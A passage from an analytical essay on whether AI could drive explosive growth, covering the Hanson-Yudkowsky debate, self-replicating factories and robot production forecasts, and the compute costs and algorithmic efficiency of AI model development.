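The causes don't fit well either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers. Hanson thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that the key change was that specialists who worked somewhat like scientists formed networks, which became possible only once the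 economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson granted that, other things equal, more "meta" innovations are probably stronger, but he claimed that this link is weaker than Yudkowsky's argument required. He added that an AI able to change its own design might not know which changes would be useful.

The test relies on only three accelerations, and historians still argue about what caused them. Hanson's explanation of industry also supports the opposing view more than he acknowledged. A network of specialists who share what they learn is a better way of producing inventions, so if he was right about industry, a change in how inventions are produced did raise growth, though it was not the change at the top of the ranking.

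Farming is a different case because, on Yudkowsky's account, it first multiplied the number of minds and only later improved how they worked. He replied that farming mattered because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, some of whom could specialize, and specialists in cities then invented writing.

### What to measure

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Hanson had measured population and output, which show how many copies of a design exist, when he should have measured how fast designs improve.

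The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new type of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy a day but hunts 20 per cent better. The new wolves will replace the old ones, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the same land now feeds about 9 per cent fewer wolves. Better weapons might similarly shrink a human population. Yudkowsky also recalled a remark by the investor Warren Buffett or Charlie Munger about industries in which every firm has to buy the latest cost-saving machine, customers get all the benefit, and the firms' investors see little return.

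The complexity of organisms is no easier to measure. A liver fluke, a simple-looking parasite, passes through many body forms in snails, on grass and in sheep. Whether that makes it more advanced than a mammal depends on what you count. Yudkowsky would have preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sexual reproduction to have shortened that time, but didn't think anyone could determine this from fossils.

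He was right about the wolves, and his reply weakens both Hanson's test and the historical support for his own view. If a change to the meta level can have no visible effect on population or output, the great accelerations aren't evidence that such changes are powerful. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would cause an acceleration if past accelerations had no particular connection with the meta level.

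Yudkowsky's theory is testable in principle. For example, he guessed that evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit, and suggested that biologists could check this in a laboratory. But the theory can fit almost any history of growth because it has many adjustable parts, including how much improvement a given effort produces and how many easy improvements lie nearby. Yudkowsky said that he used it only for easy questions, which he compared to asking whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period.

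Whether AI will improve itself explosively is not an easy question. A theory of how fast designs improve is also of limited use for forecasting economic growth until someone connects it to output. Yudkowsky (2013) partly accepts this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which calls for each side to write down how much improvement it expects from a given investment in intelligence and which historical observations would prove it wrong.

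### Engelbart's tools

Both men also discussed a real attempt to use tools to improve tools. Hanson introduced it by imagining a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools good at improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

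The closest real example he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. He then led a team that tried this, and in 1968 they showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart thought that using better tools to build still better ones could lead to a lot of progress, though he never claimed that his team could take over the world.

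Douglas Engelbart's work on tools for improving invention didn't speed up growth. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The lack of money doesn't fully explain the result, because the team had already spent years with tools that most people wouldn't see for decades. Robin Hanson points out that those tools didn't seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

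Hanson's explanation is that a good tool takes thousands of small ideas as well as a few brilliant ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that each improvement in the cycle led to too little further improvement. His 2013 paper describes this kind of feedback with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. For tools, k would be the size of the next improvement relative to the one that led to it.

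Suppose the mouse and the rest of the system made Engelbart's team 10 per cent faster at building tools, and k was 0.1. The extra speed would bring a further gain of 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 11 per cent. With a k of 0.9, the gains would add up to 100 per cent, making the team twice as fast. The total would grow without limit only if k were 1 or more. These hypothetical values show that even quite a strong feedback loop can produce a limited total gain.

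Yudkowsky suggested that a computer gave people about a 10 per cent advantage on various kinds of problem. Hanson found this hard to believe, since modern office workers seem far more than 10 per cent more productive than those of the 1950s, especially if they make software. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that goes back into toolmaking matters for k, and that most of it doesn't go there. A spreadsheet may save an accountant hours a day, but the accountant doesn't spend those hours making better spreadsheets. People also still do most of the thinking in toolmaking, even when they have a computer mouse.

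These explanations fit together. If most of the ideas that a tool needs come from a large community, a small team can speed up only a small part of its own progress, and its k will be low. The computing industry as a whole should have a higher k, because it includes the community. But even for the industry, steady exponential progress in chips required a large and growing research effort.

Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO shows that a system can have access to its own methods and still fail to keep improving. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, which it could also apply to themselves. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played against a human before. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people see which changes are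 worth trying. Hanson similarly warned that an AI might be able to change its own design without knowing how to do it well.

### Tools have always built tools

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used their most advanced tools to build the next ones, and that computers already do calculations in that process that no human could do. He suggests that if machines improving machines were enough to cause an explosion, one should have happened by now.

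He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips make those computers more powerful, so they take over more of the design work. Despite this direct feedback loop, Intel's growth has slowed in percentage terms, as Google's has.

A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop because a firm can slow down once it has won most of its market. Transistor counts are a better measure, and they support Naam's point. Their growth was fast but steady, so the loop between chips and chip design didn't make that growth accelerate.

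Vinding also argues that even if human programmers were the main obstacle to better AI, which he doubts, a million times as many artificial ones would soon hit another bottleneck, such as the supply of chips or energy. Overcoming those limits would require expanding much of the economy, so he thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but sees little sign of another acceleration in recent trends.

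The best answer to Vinding is that every earlier loop depended on human brains, which it couldn't improve. Intel's chips could make its engineers more productive, but they couldn't produce more engineers. Yudkowsky points out that people invested the gains from farming, science and computers in further discoveries, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how those neurons work. An AI might be able to make equivalent changes to itself.

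This answer explains why the long history of tools building tools doesn't rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that one will happen, because removing one limit may only expose the next. Suppose software does nine tenths of the work of designing a chip, and does it instantly. Engineers still have to do the remaining tenth, so design can go at most ten times as fast, and further improvements to that software make no difference. An AI system that could also do the last tenth would remove this limit on design, but making chips in large numbers would still take factories and power stations.

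## Robots that build robots and factories

The earlier growth example assumed that robots could build factories and power stations without outside help. Real robots need motors, chips, steel, electricity and repairs, so how fast they could multiply depends partly on how much of this they can provide for themselves.

### Von Neumann's constructor

A machine that copies itself may seem impossible for two reasons. First, perhaps machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Second, a machine that worked from a description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

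The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around both problems. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which has an arm and a memory tape and is surrounded by spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second machine. It then gives the new machine a copy of the tape and switches it on. Because the machine only has to duplicate the tape, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann later proved a version of the result for a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

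Self-copying machines are therefore logically possible. But von Neumann's machine is given ready-made parts, and if those parts are complex enough, copying becomes trivial. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself would technically reproduce. Engineers therefore ask about a self-reproducing production system's closure, the share of its own parts, energy and labour that it supplies.

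### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. It would start from a 100-ton "seed", very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The seed would contain mining and paving robots, a chemical plant to extract elements from lunar soil, machines to make and assemble parts, computers, and a roof of solar cells.

The team assumed that the seed would make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, then estimated that this would take between 63 and 146 tons of equipment. The team therefore assumed the one-year copying time rather than calculating it, and called its figures crude.

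After ten working years, the first of which is spent setting up, there are 512 seeds if each builds its own copy and 12,367 if all the seeds work together on one copy at a time. Working together produces more because each new seed starts helping sooner, even though the machines are no faster.

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible for particular products. Engineers sometimes call the parts that such a system cannot make for itself "vitamin parts". These are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Adding a machine to make one of them can create a need for others, since a machine that makes ball bearings has parts of its own.

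The last few per cent of closure would also require processing much more lunar soil. The team calculated that a factory with 90 per cent closure would have to process 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of useful output. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements in American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth. The calculation covers only the supply of elements, not whether the factory could turn them into computer chips.

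### How imports set the pace

Suppose a country has 1,000 robots, each weighing 100 kilograms, that can double their number every year. The robots can make 95 kilograms of each new robot, but foreign suppliers have to provide the other 5 kilograms and can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, enough for 10,000 new robots.

The import limit makes no difference for the first four years. In the fifth, the robots could build 16,000 more robots but have imported parts for only 10,000. From then on they add 10,000 a year, however many robots there are. The table shows the result for different levels of closure, with the same 50 tonnes of imports.

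| Closure | Most robots added per year | Robots after 10 years | Robots after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 43,000 | 93,000 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 76,000 | 176,000 |
| 99% | 50,000 | 264,000 | 764,000 |
| 100% | No limit | 1,024,000 | About 1 billion |

The percentage of parts that a system imports matters less than how fast the supply of those parts can grow. If the suppliers' output stays fixed, moving from 95 to 99 per cent closure eventually gives the country five times as many robots, but the number still increases by a fixed amount each year. Only full closure lets it keep doubling. If the suppliers expanded by 10 per cent a year, the number of robots would eventually grow by 10 per cent a year too. If the suppliers could double their output every year, the imports wouldn't slow the growth in robots at all.

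Labour can also be the missing input. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems and robots could maintain and expand themselves without people. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person still has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how that number changes, which would amount to measuring the closure of labour.

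### Printers and robot makers

RepRap is a project to design a 3D printer that can make parts for more printers. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) reported that the machine could make 70 per cent of its parts, not including its electronic chips, and that people had to assemble it. Even so, they estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Starting from a single printer, that would be a doubling every two and a half months. The printer's inability to make all its own parts did little to slow its spread, because people could buy the rest and were happy to do the assembly.

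Copying didn't remain the main way to get a printer, though. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that hardly any RepRap owners printed other printers, and that a mass-produced version cost much less. This is one enthusiast's account, not a survey, but it is plausible that a general-purpose machine could copy itself and still be a worse way of making copies than a specialised factory.

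Industrial robots have a similar history. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots under the supervision of 100 people. The firm expected output to grow from $70 million to $300 million a year within five years, while its workforce only doubled. Yet the world's robot population has not grown explosively, and its most recent doubling took six years, according to Forethought. Robots at a plant like this do only part of the work of making a robot, and people and other machines do the rest.

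### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers what would happen if robots and AI did all of the work. The analysis has three stages.

In the AI-directed labour stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems watch through cameras and tell them how to do it better. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance would make workers about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. This would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate may be too optimistic about firms, because the best ones often have better equipment as well as better managers.

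In the robot factory stage, machines replace the workers. Forethought imagines many kinds of machines, spread across many factories, that can together make more of all their own components.

In the nanotechnology stage, tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Forethought guesses at their maximum speed of reproduction by looking at small organisms, which usually reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative stage. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply quickly, but not that something able to rebuild an industrial economy could.

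Forethought uses two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the robot factory stage, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

Forethought estimates how quickly factories could double the stock of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its physical capital. If all of that value had been new capital, the total would have doubled in about two years. Doubling could take longer, because new factories often take more than a year to build and people's labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought thinks that better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. It concludes that doubling would take about a year or less.

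The first half of this calculation uses data, but the step from two years to one depends on a judgement about AI management. The data also cover only manufacturing. Mines and power stations typically need more capital for each dollar of output, so including them would probably lengthen the estimated time.

The other estimate, to which Forethought gives less weight, is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. Including the cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raises this to between one and two years. Forethought then reduces it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the office work that goes into making a robot.

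This result depends heavily on how good the robots are. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, today's robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they might work 20 hours a day. Such a robot would do two to seven hours of human work a day and, at the same wage, take roughly 3 to 10 years to earn $100,000, even before anyone built a new factory. Forethought is asking about much better robots, so the comparison doesn't refute its result, but the one-year figure isn't a forecast for robots already on sale.

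Forethought isn't entirely consistent about the figure either. It suggests about a year in the main text, but ends the appendix with "a few years" and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years.

### Learning curves

Robots might also get cheaper as factories make more of them. A learning curve describes how the cost of a product falls each time production doubles. If it takes d doublings to halve the cost, then after n doublings the cost is:

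C = C₀ × 2^(−n/d)

Forethought collects estimates of d from other industries. They range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware, from 2 to 10 for energy and from 1 to 10 for chemicals. The estimate is 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. An investment firm estimates 1 for robots but hasn't published the data. Overall, Forethought guesses that robots would double in number between one and five times before their cost halved.

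If robots build robots, halving the cost also halves the doubling time, so each doubling is faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Without learning, the number of robots would take ten years to grow about a thousandfold. With learning, it would take 5.8 years if d is 5, 4.4 years if d is 3, and 2 years if d is 1. Learning pushes the elasticity discussed earlier above 1, so growth accelerates.

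That would be a dramatic change, so it matters whether the curves apply. The figures for the whole economy and for chips come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than units produced, so Forethought has to assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. It also warns that another part of the system, such as a machine the factories depend on, might have a worse learning curve and hold back everything else.

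### Making robots with ordinary factories

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that once robots can do people's physical work, the world might be making a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car plants. He assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, so a humanoid that costs $100,000 today would cost under $10,000 after about eleven doublings.

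In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) are more cautious. They mostly leave out robots that build robots. Starting from recent trends, they ask how fast ordinary engineers and workers could expand production if demand suddenly became enormous.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
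| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They don't trust the humanoid trend, because so few humanoids exist and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière use wartime production to estimate the effect of a surge in demand. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. With a similar surge today, production of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and production of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones every 10 to 16 months. The comparison is generous because wartime governments could order car makers to build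 tanks, but a robot that could do most manual work might attract even more money than a war.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a new factory in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

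The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid needs six, so that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if the reducers were used for nothing else. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful. Like the imported parts in the closure example, reducers are a small share of each robot but can limit how many robots are built.

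Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand production of reducers 10 to 30 times in response to a surge in demand. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. Even 15 million is far below Todd's billion. His argument relies on the amount of material that car plants handle, which suggests the world could process enough metal, but not that it could make enough precision gears.

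Even the cautious forecast, which goes from 16,000 humanoids a year in 2025 to between 5 and 10 million in 2030, would mean doubling production roughly every seven or eight months. That is faster than Forethought's estimate for robots that reproduce themselves, even though people would be building them. A small industry can grow quickly by taking workers, factories and parts from larger ones. Once robot production uses a large share of the world's industry, it can only grow as fast as that industry does. A short doubling time for humanoids today is therefore not evidence that robots have started to reproduce.

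### Data, hands and testing

These forecasts assume that someone first builds a capable robot. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a good case that doing so takes more than a highly intelligent AI.

Language models learned from enormous amounts of text, but there is no comparable record of robots handling objects. Collecting one is slow because a robot has to attempt each task in the real world, where mistakes can break things. Simulations can help with planning, but it's hard to make them realistic enough to teach fine movements.

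The data problem has eased somewhat. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Generalist AI trained a model on more than 270,000 hours of real handling data. The model's successor, announced in April 2026, reportedly succeeded 99 per cent of the time on several dexterous tasks, up from 64 per cent. These figures need independent confirmation. Even with a 99 per cent success rate on each step, a robot would complete a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Epoch AI identifies coping with new tasks as the main bottleneck, since most demonstrations show robots doing tasks they have specifically trained for.

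A reader of the Inference Magazine essay objected that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI much more capable than people should manage at least as well without a vast collection of robot data. The objection is strong on the question of data, and it suggests that existing robot bodies could do more than their software currently allows.

The argument is less convincing on hardware. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one recent robot hand has 94 sensors. Better sensors and artificial muscles depend on new materials, and engineers have to find out how those materials hold up after a month of hard use. An AI might need fewer rounds of testing, but it would still have to wait for the results.

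### Delays and prototypes

In the earlier farm example, a better factory helped more slowly than a software update because the extra robots took time to accumulate. Upgrading a real factory takes time too. Suppose a country has a million robots that don't wear out and makes 200,000 more each year. Engineers could make all the robots 20 per cent more productive with a software update, fit a 20 per cent better arm to new robots only, or spend a year upgrading the factory so that it makes 20 per cent more robots. The table shows how much more work the robots do in each case.

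| Improvement | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Software for all robots | 20% | 20% |
| A better arm on new robots | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| A more productive factory | 2.9% | 12% |

A forecaster who looked at the first two years would conclude that the factory upgrade had hardly mattered.

The same delays make a prototype a poor guide to the number of robots five years later. Manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production could reach about 16 million a year by 2030 if it kept doubling every 6 months. It would reach 1 million if it grew at the rate of four-legged robots, and only about 24,000 at the rate of robotic arms. Forecasters can't determine which of these rates to use from seeing what one humanoid can do.

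Cotra and Lee disagree about how far forecasts can rely on a trend in robot production. Cotra suggests that if capable robots existed and their production was doubling every year, it would be sensible to extrapolate, as people do with solar panels. Lee accepts this for manufacturing but thinks repairs are much harder to predict. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots. He once wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

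Reliability matters even more if robots build robots. In the earlier example, the number of robots grew by 50 per cent a year, but none wore out. If robots lasted five years on average, a fifth would fail each year and growth would fall to 30 per cent. If they lasted only two years, they would wear out as fast as they could build replacements, and their number would not grow.

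## How AI systems are produced

An AI developer makes a model only once, and the resulting file doesn't wear out, unlike robots, which wear out and have to be built one at a time. Nearly all the cost of making a model therefore comes before the first copy exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

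### From an idea to a released model

Work on a new model usually starts with ideas for changing how the last one was made. For example, a researcher might propose a different optimizer, the rule for how much to adjust each of the model's numbers during training. A full-scale test would be very expensive, so researchers train small models with and without the change and compare them.

Tests on small models can mislead researchers about what will work on large ones. Ho (2026), in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, though such training matters a great deal for larger models. Researchers therefore need to repeat promising tests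 on models of several sizes.

Other teams prepare the data. They filter web pages, pay experts to write problems and solutions, and use existing models to generate more examples, known as synthetic data. They also build training environments, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. One environment might contain buggy software and a program that checks whether the model has fixed it.

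The large training run comes next. In its main stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. At $2 an hour per chip, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $350 million.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but often makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. This post-training includes fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in the training environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since the start of 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

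Finally, the developer deploys the model. Engineers write standing instructions for it, connect it to tools such as a search engine, and decide how much computation to use for each answer. These choices can make the model much more useful without further training.

### What survives the next model

Some improvements belong to only one model. If the developer deleted the finished model and had to train another, the work on those improvements would be lost, but other work would make the new model better or cheaper.

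| Improvement | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| A prompt tuned to one model's quirks | Very little |
| A connection between a model and a tool | The tool, but perhaps not the model's skill in using it |
| One round of fine-tuning | The examples, but not the changes to the model |
| A better optimizer | The whole method |
| A better data pipeline | The software and the data |
| A training environment | The environment, until models master its tasks |

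An improvement that carries over to later models can still have only a level effect. A new optimizer might halve the computation needed to train every later model, but efficiency will keep growing only if further improvements follow or existing ones become more valuable as training runs grow.

Several entries in the table combine improving an AI system with improving what produces AI systems. A round of fine-tuning on medical questions improves only the model being tuned, but the developer can reuse the questions to train the next one. Similarly, a training environment where models practice fixing software improves the current model and can be used again for later ones. It becomes less useful as models improve, because they stop learning from tasks that all of them solve.

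Engineering for a particular set of chips also carries over only in part. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, gives the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one step of the calculation, which reportedly tripled the speed of some training setups. The gains from such work are limited, since chips can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time, and engineers have to redo some of the work whenever the hardware changes. Suppose a developer buys more chips and the share of their capacity in use falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Engineers who restore it to 60 per cent make training 1.5 times as fast, but an outsider comparing this year with last year would see no gain in utilization.

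Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT. It had 40 per cent fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and used only 3 per cent of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation can provide an existing level of capability with far less computation, but it doesn't by itself give the developer a better model than the larger one.

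### What the other 90 per cent bought

Final training runs use a small part of the computation that goes into AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this, or 10 per cent, went to the final training of models it released or announced. The $500 million covers both pre-training and post-training.

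According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI's R&D compute spending outside final training runs went to experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, which can include training models that are never released. Outsiders don't know how much went to each.

The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the share spent on final runs would be about 12 per cent. If those runs had also cost twice as much as estimated, the share would be about 24 per cent, still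 a small minority.

The pattern is similar at two Chinese companies whose budgets were a small fraction of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because chips often sit idle during research when a job has failed or someone is debugging it.

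Only part of the 90 per cent is investment in better ways of making models. An experiment that identifies a better optimizer can help every later model, but synthetic data for one model's training is closer to a raw material. The 90 per cent also omits the part of the research budget spent on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

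If most of the cost of developing a model is in finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from someone else could make a similar model for much less. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax's figure fits this expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to tell whether it holds in general.

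More recent accounts are less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. That total includes experiments and final runs, so it can't show whether the 2024 split still holds.

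### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Efficiency gains are hard to measure because companies often don't publish how much compute they used. Researchers can choose a level of capability, find several models that reached it, and see how the compute required fell over time. But with only a few models, the results can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

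Another approach is to fit one equation to many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a common scale of capability, and its method comes down to something like this:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b captures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers could keep the score the same and divide the training compute by:

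e^(Δb/k)

The estimate of k from Meta's original LLaMA models is 0.18, and b rises by 0.30 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5×, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2× to 10×. This result is sensitive to k, since the same rise in b would imply a gain of 12× a year if k were 0.12.

The equation also assumes, falsely, that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that this assumption could make estimates far too high or far too low. According to Epoch AI, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one published figure.

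Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates that cover different things, although forecasters often compare them directly. The Epoch AI essay reports the ranges below.

| Yearly gain | Origin | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only | 1.5× to 64× |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, with some later gains | 2× to 40× |
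| 10× | Ho, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 2× to 50× |

People use these numbers loosely. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe the middle estimate as 3.5× for the "entire stack", meaning every stage of training, while the Epoch AI essay lists it as 3×, covering mostly pre-training. The narrower description seems safer because there is so little public data on post-training compute.

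The 10× figure is one person's tentative best guess. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3× figure. Anthropic once informally estimated, without explanation, that post-training efficiency also improves by 3× a year. If both 3× estimates were right and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9× a year.

If training becomes 3× more efficient each year, a training run that needs 60,000 chips for 120 days would need 20,000 of the same chips after one year and about 6,700 after two. If it becomes 10× more efficient each year, the run would need 6,000 chips after one year and 600 after two.

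### Many ideas or a few big ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the better algorithms that might explain an efficiency gain of 3× a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate implied that efficiency had improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known changes and measured how much compute each change saved.

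Most of the changes cut training compute by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9×, less than the 21.7× that multiplying the separate gains would give. Even after adding estimates for changes they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

They found that much of the missing gain could come from changes that matter more in larger training runs. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, to transformers, which can process a whole passage in parallel during training. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. The other change was Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between making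 a model larger and giving it more data.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute used by a typical notable model in 2023 and could account for a 3,360× gain. The move to transformers contributed 352× and the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, or about 1,300× together, while everything else they counted contributed only 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight, transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 88 per cent of the gain.

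The yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then found no new algorithms and only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, a standard estimate would show a tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years. Measured against a 2018 transformer, there would be no gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this example to argue that the usual estimate of 3× a year is mostly an artefact of how researchers measure progress.

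The evidence for that conclusion is still thin. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Extrapolating to the largest training runs would span an even wider range, over which the relationship could change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains don't depend on scale, but only because there wasn't enough data to test this in detail.

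Scale also can't easily explain progress when training runs stop growing. OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes GPT-5 as an exception. The newsletter essay notes that AI capabilities kept improving in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is a more likely explanation.

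### Better data

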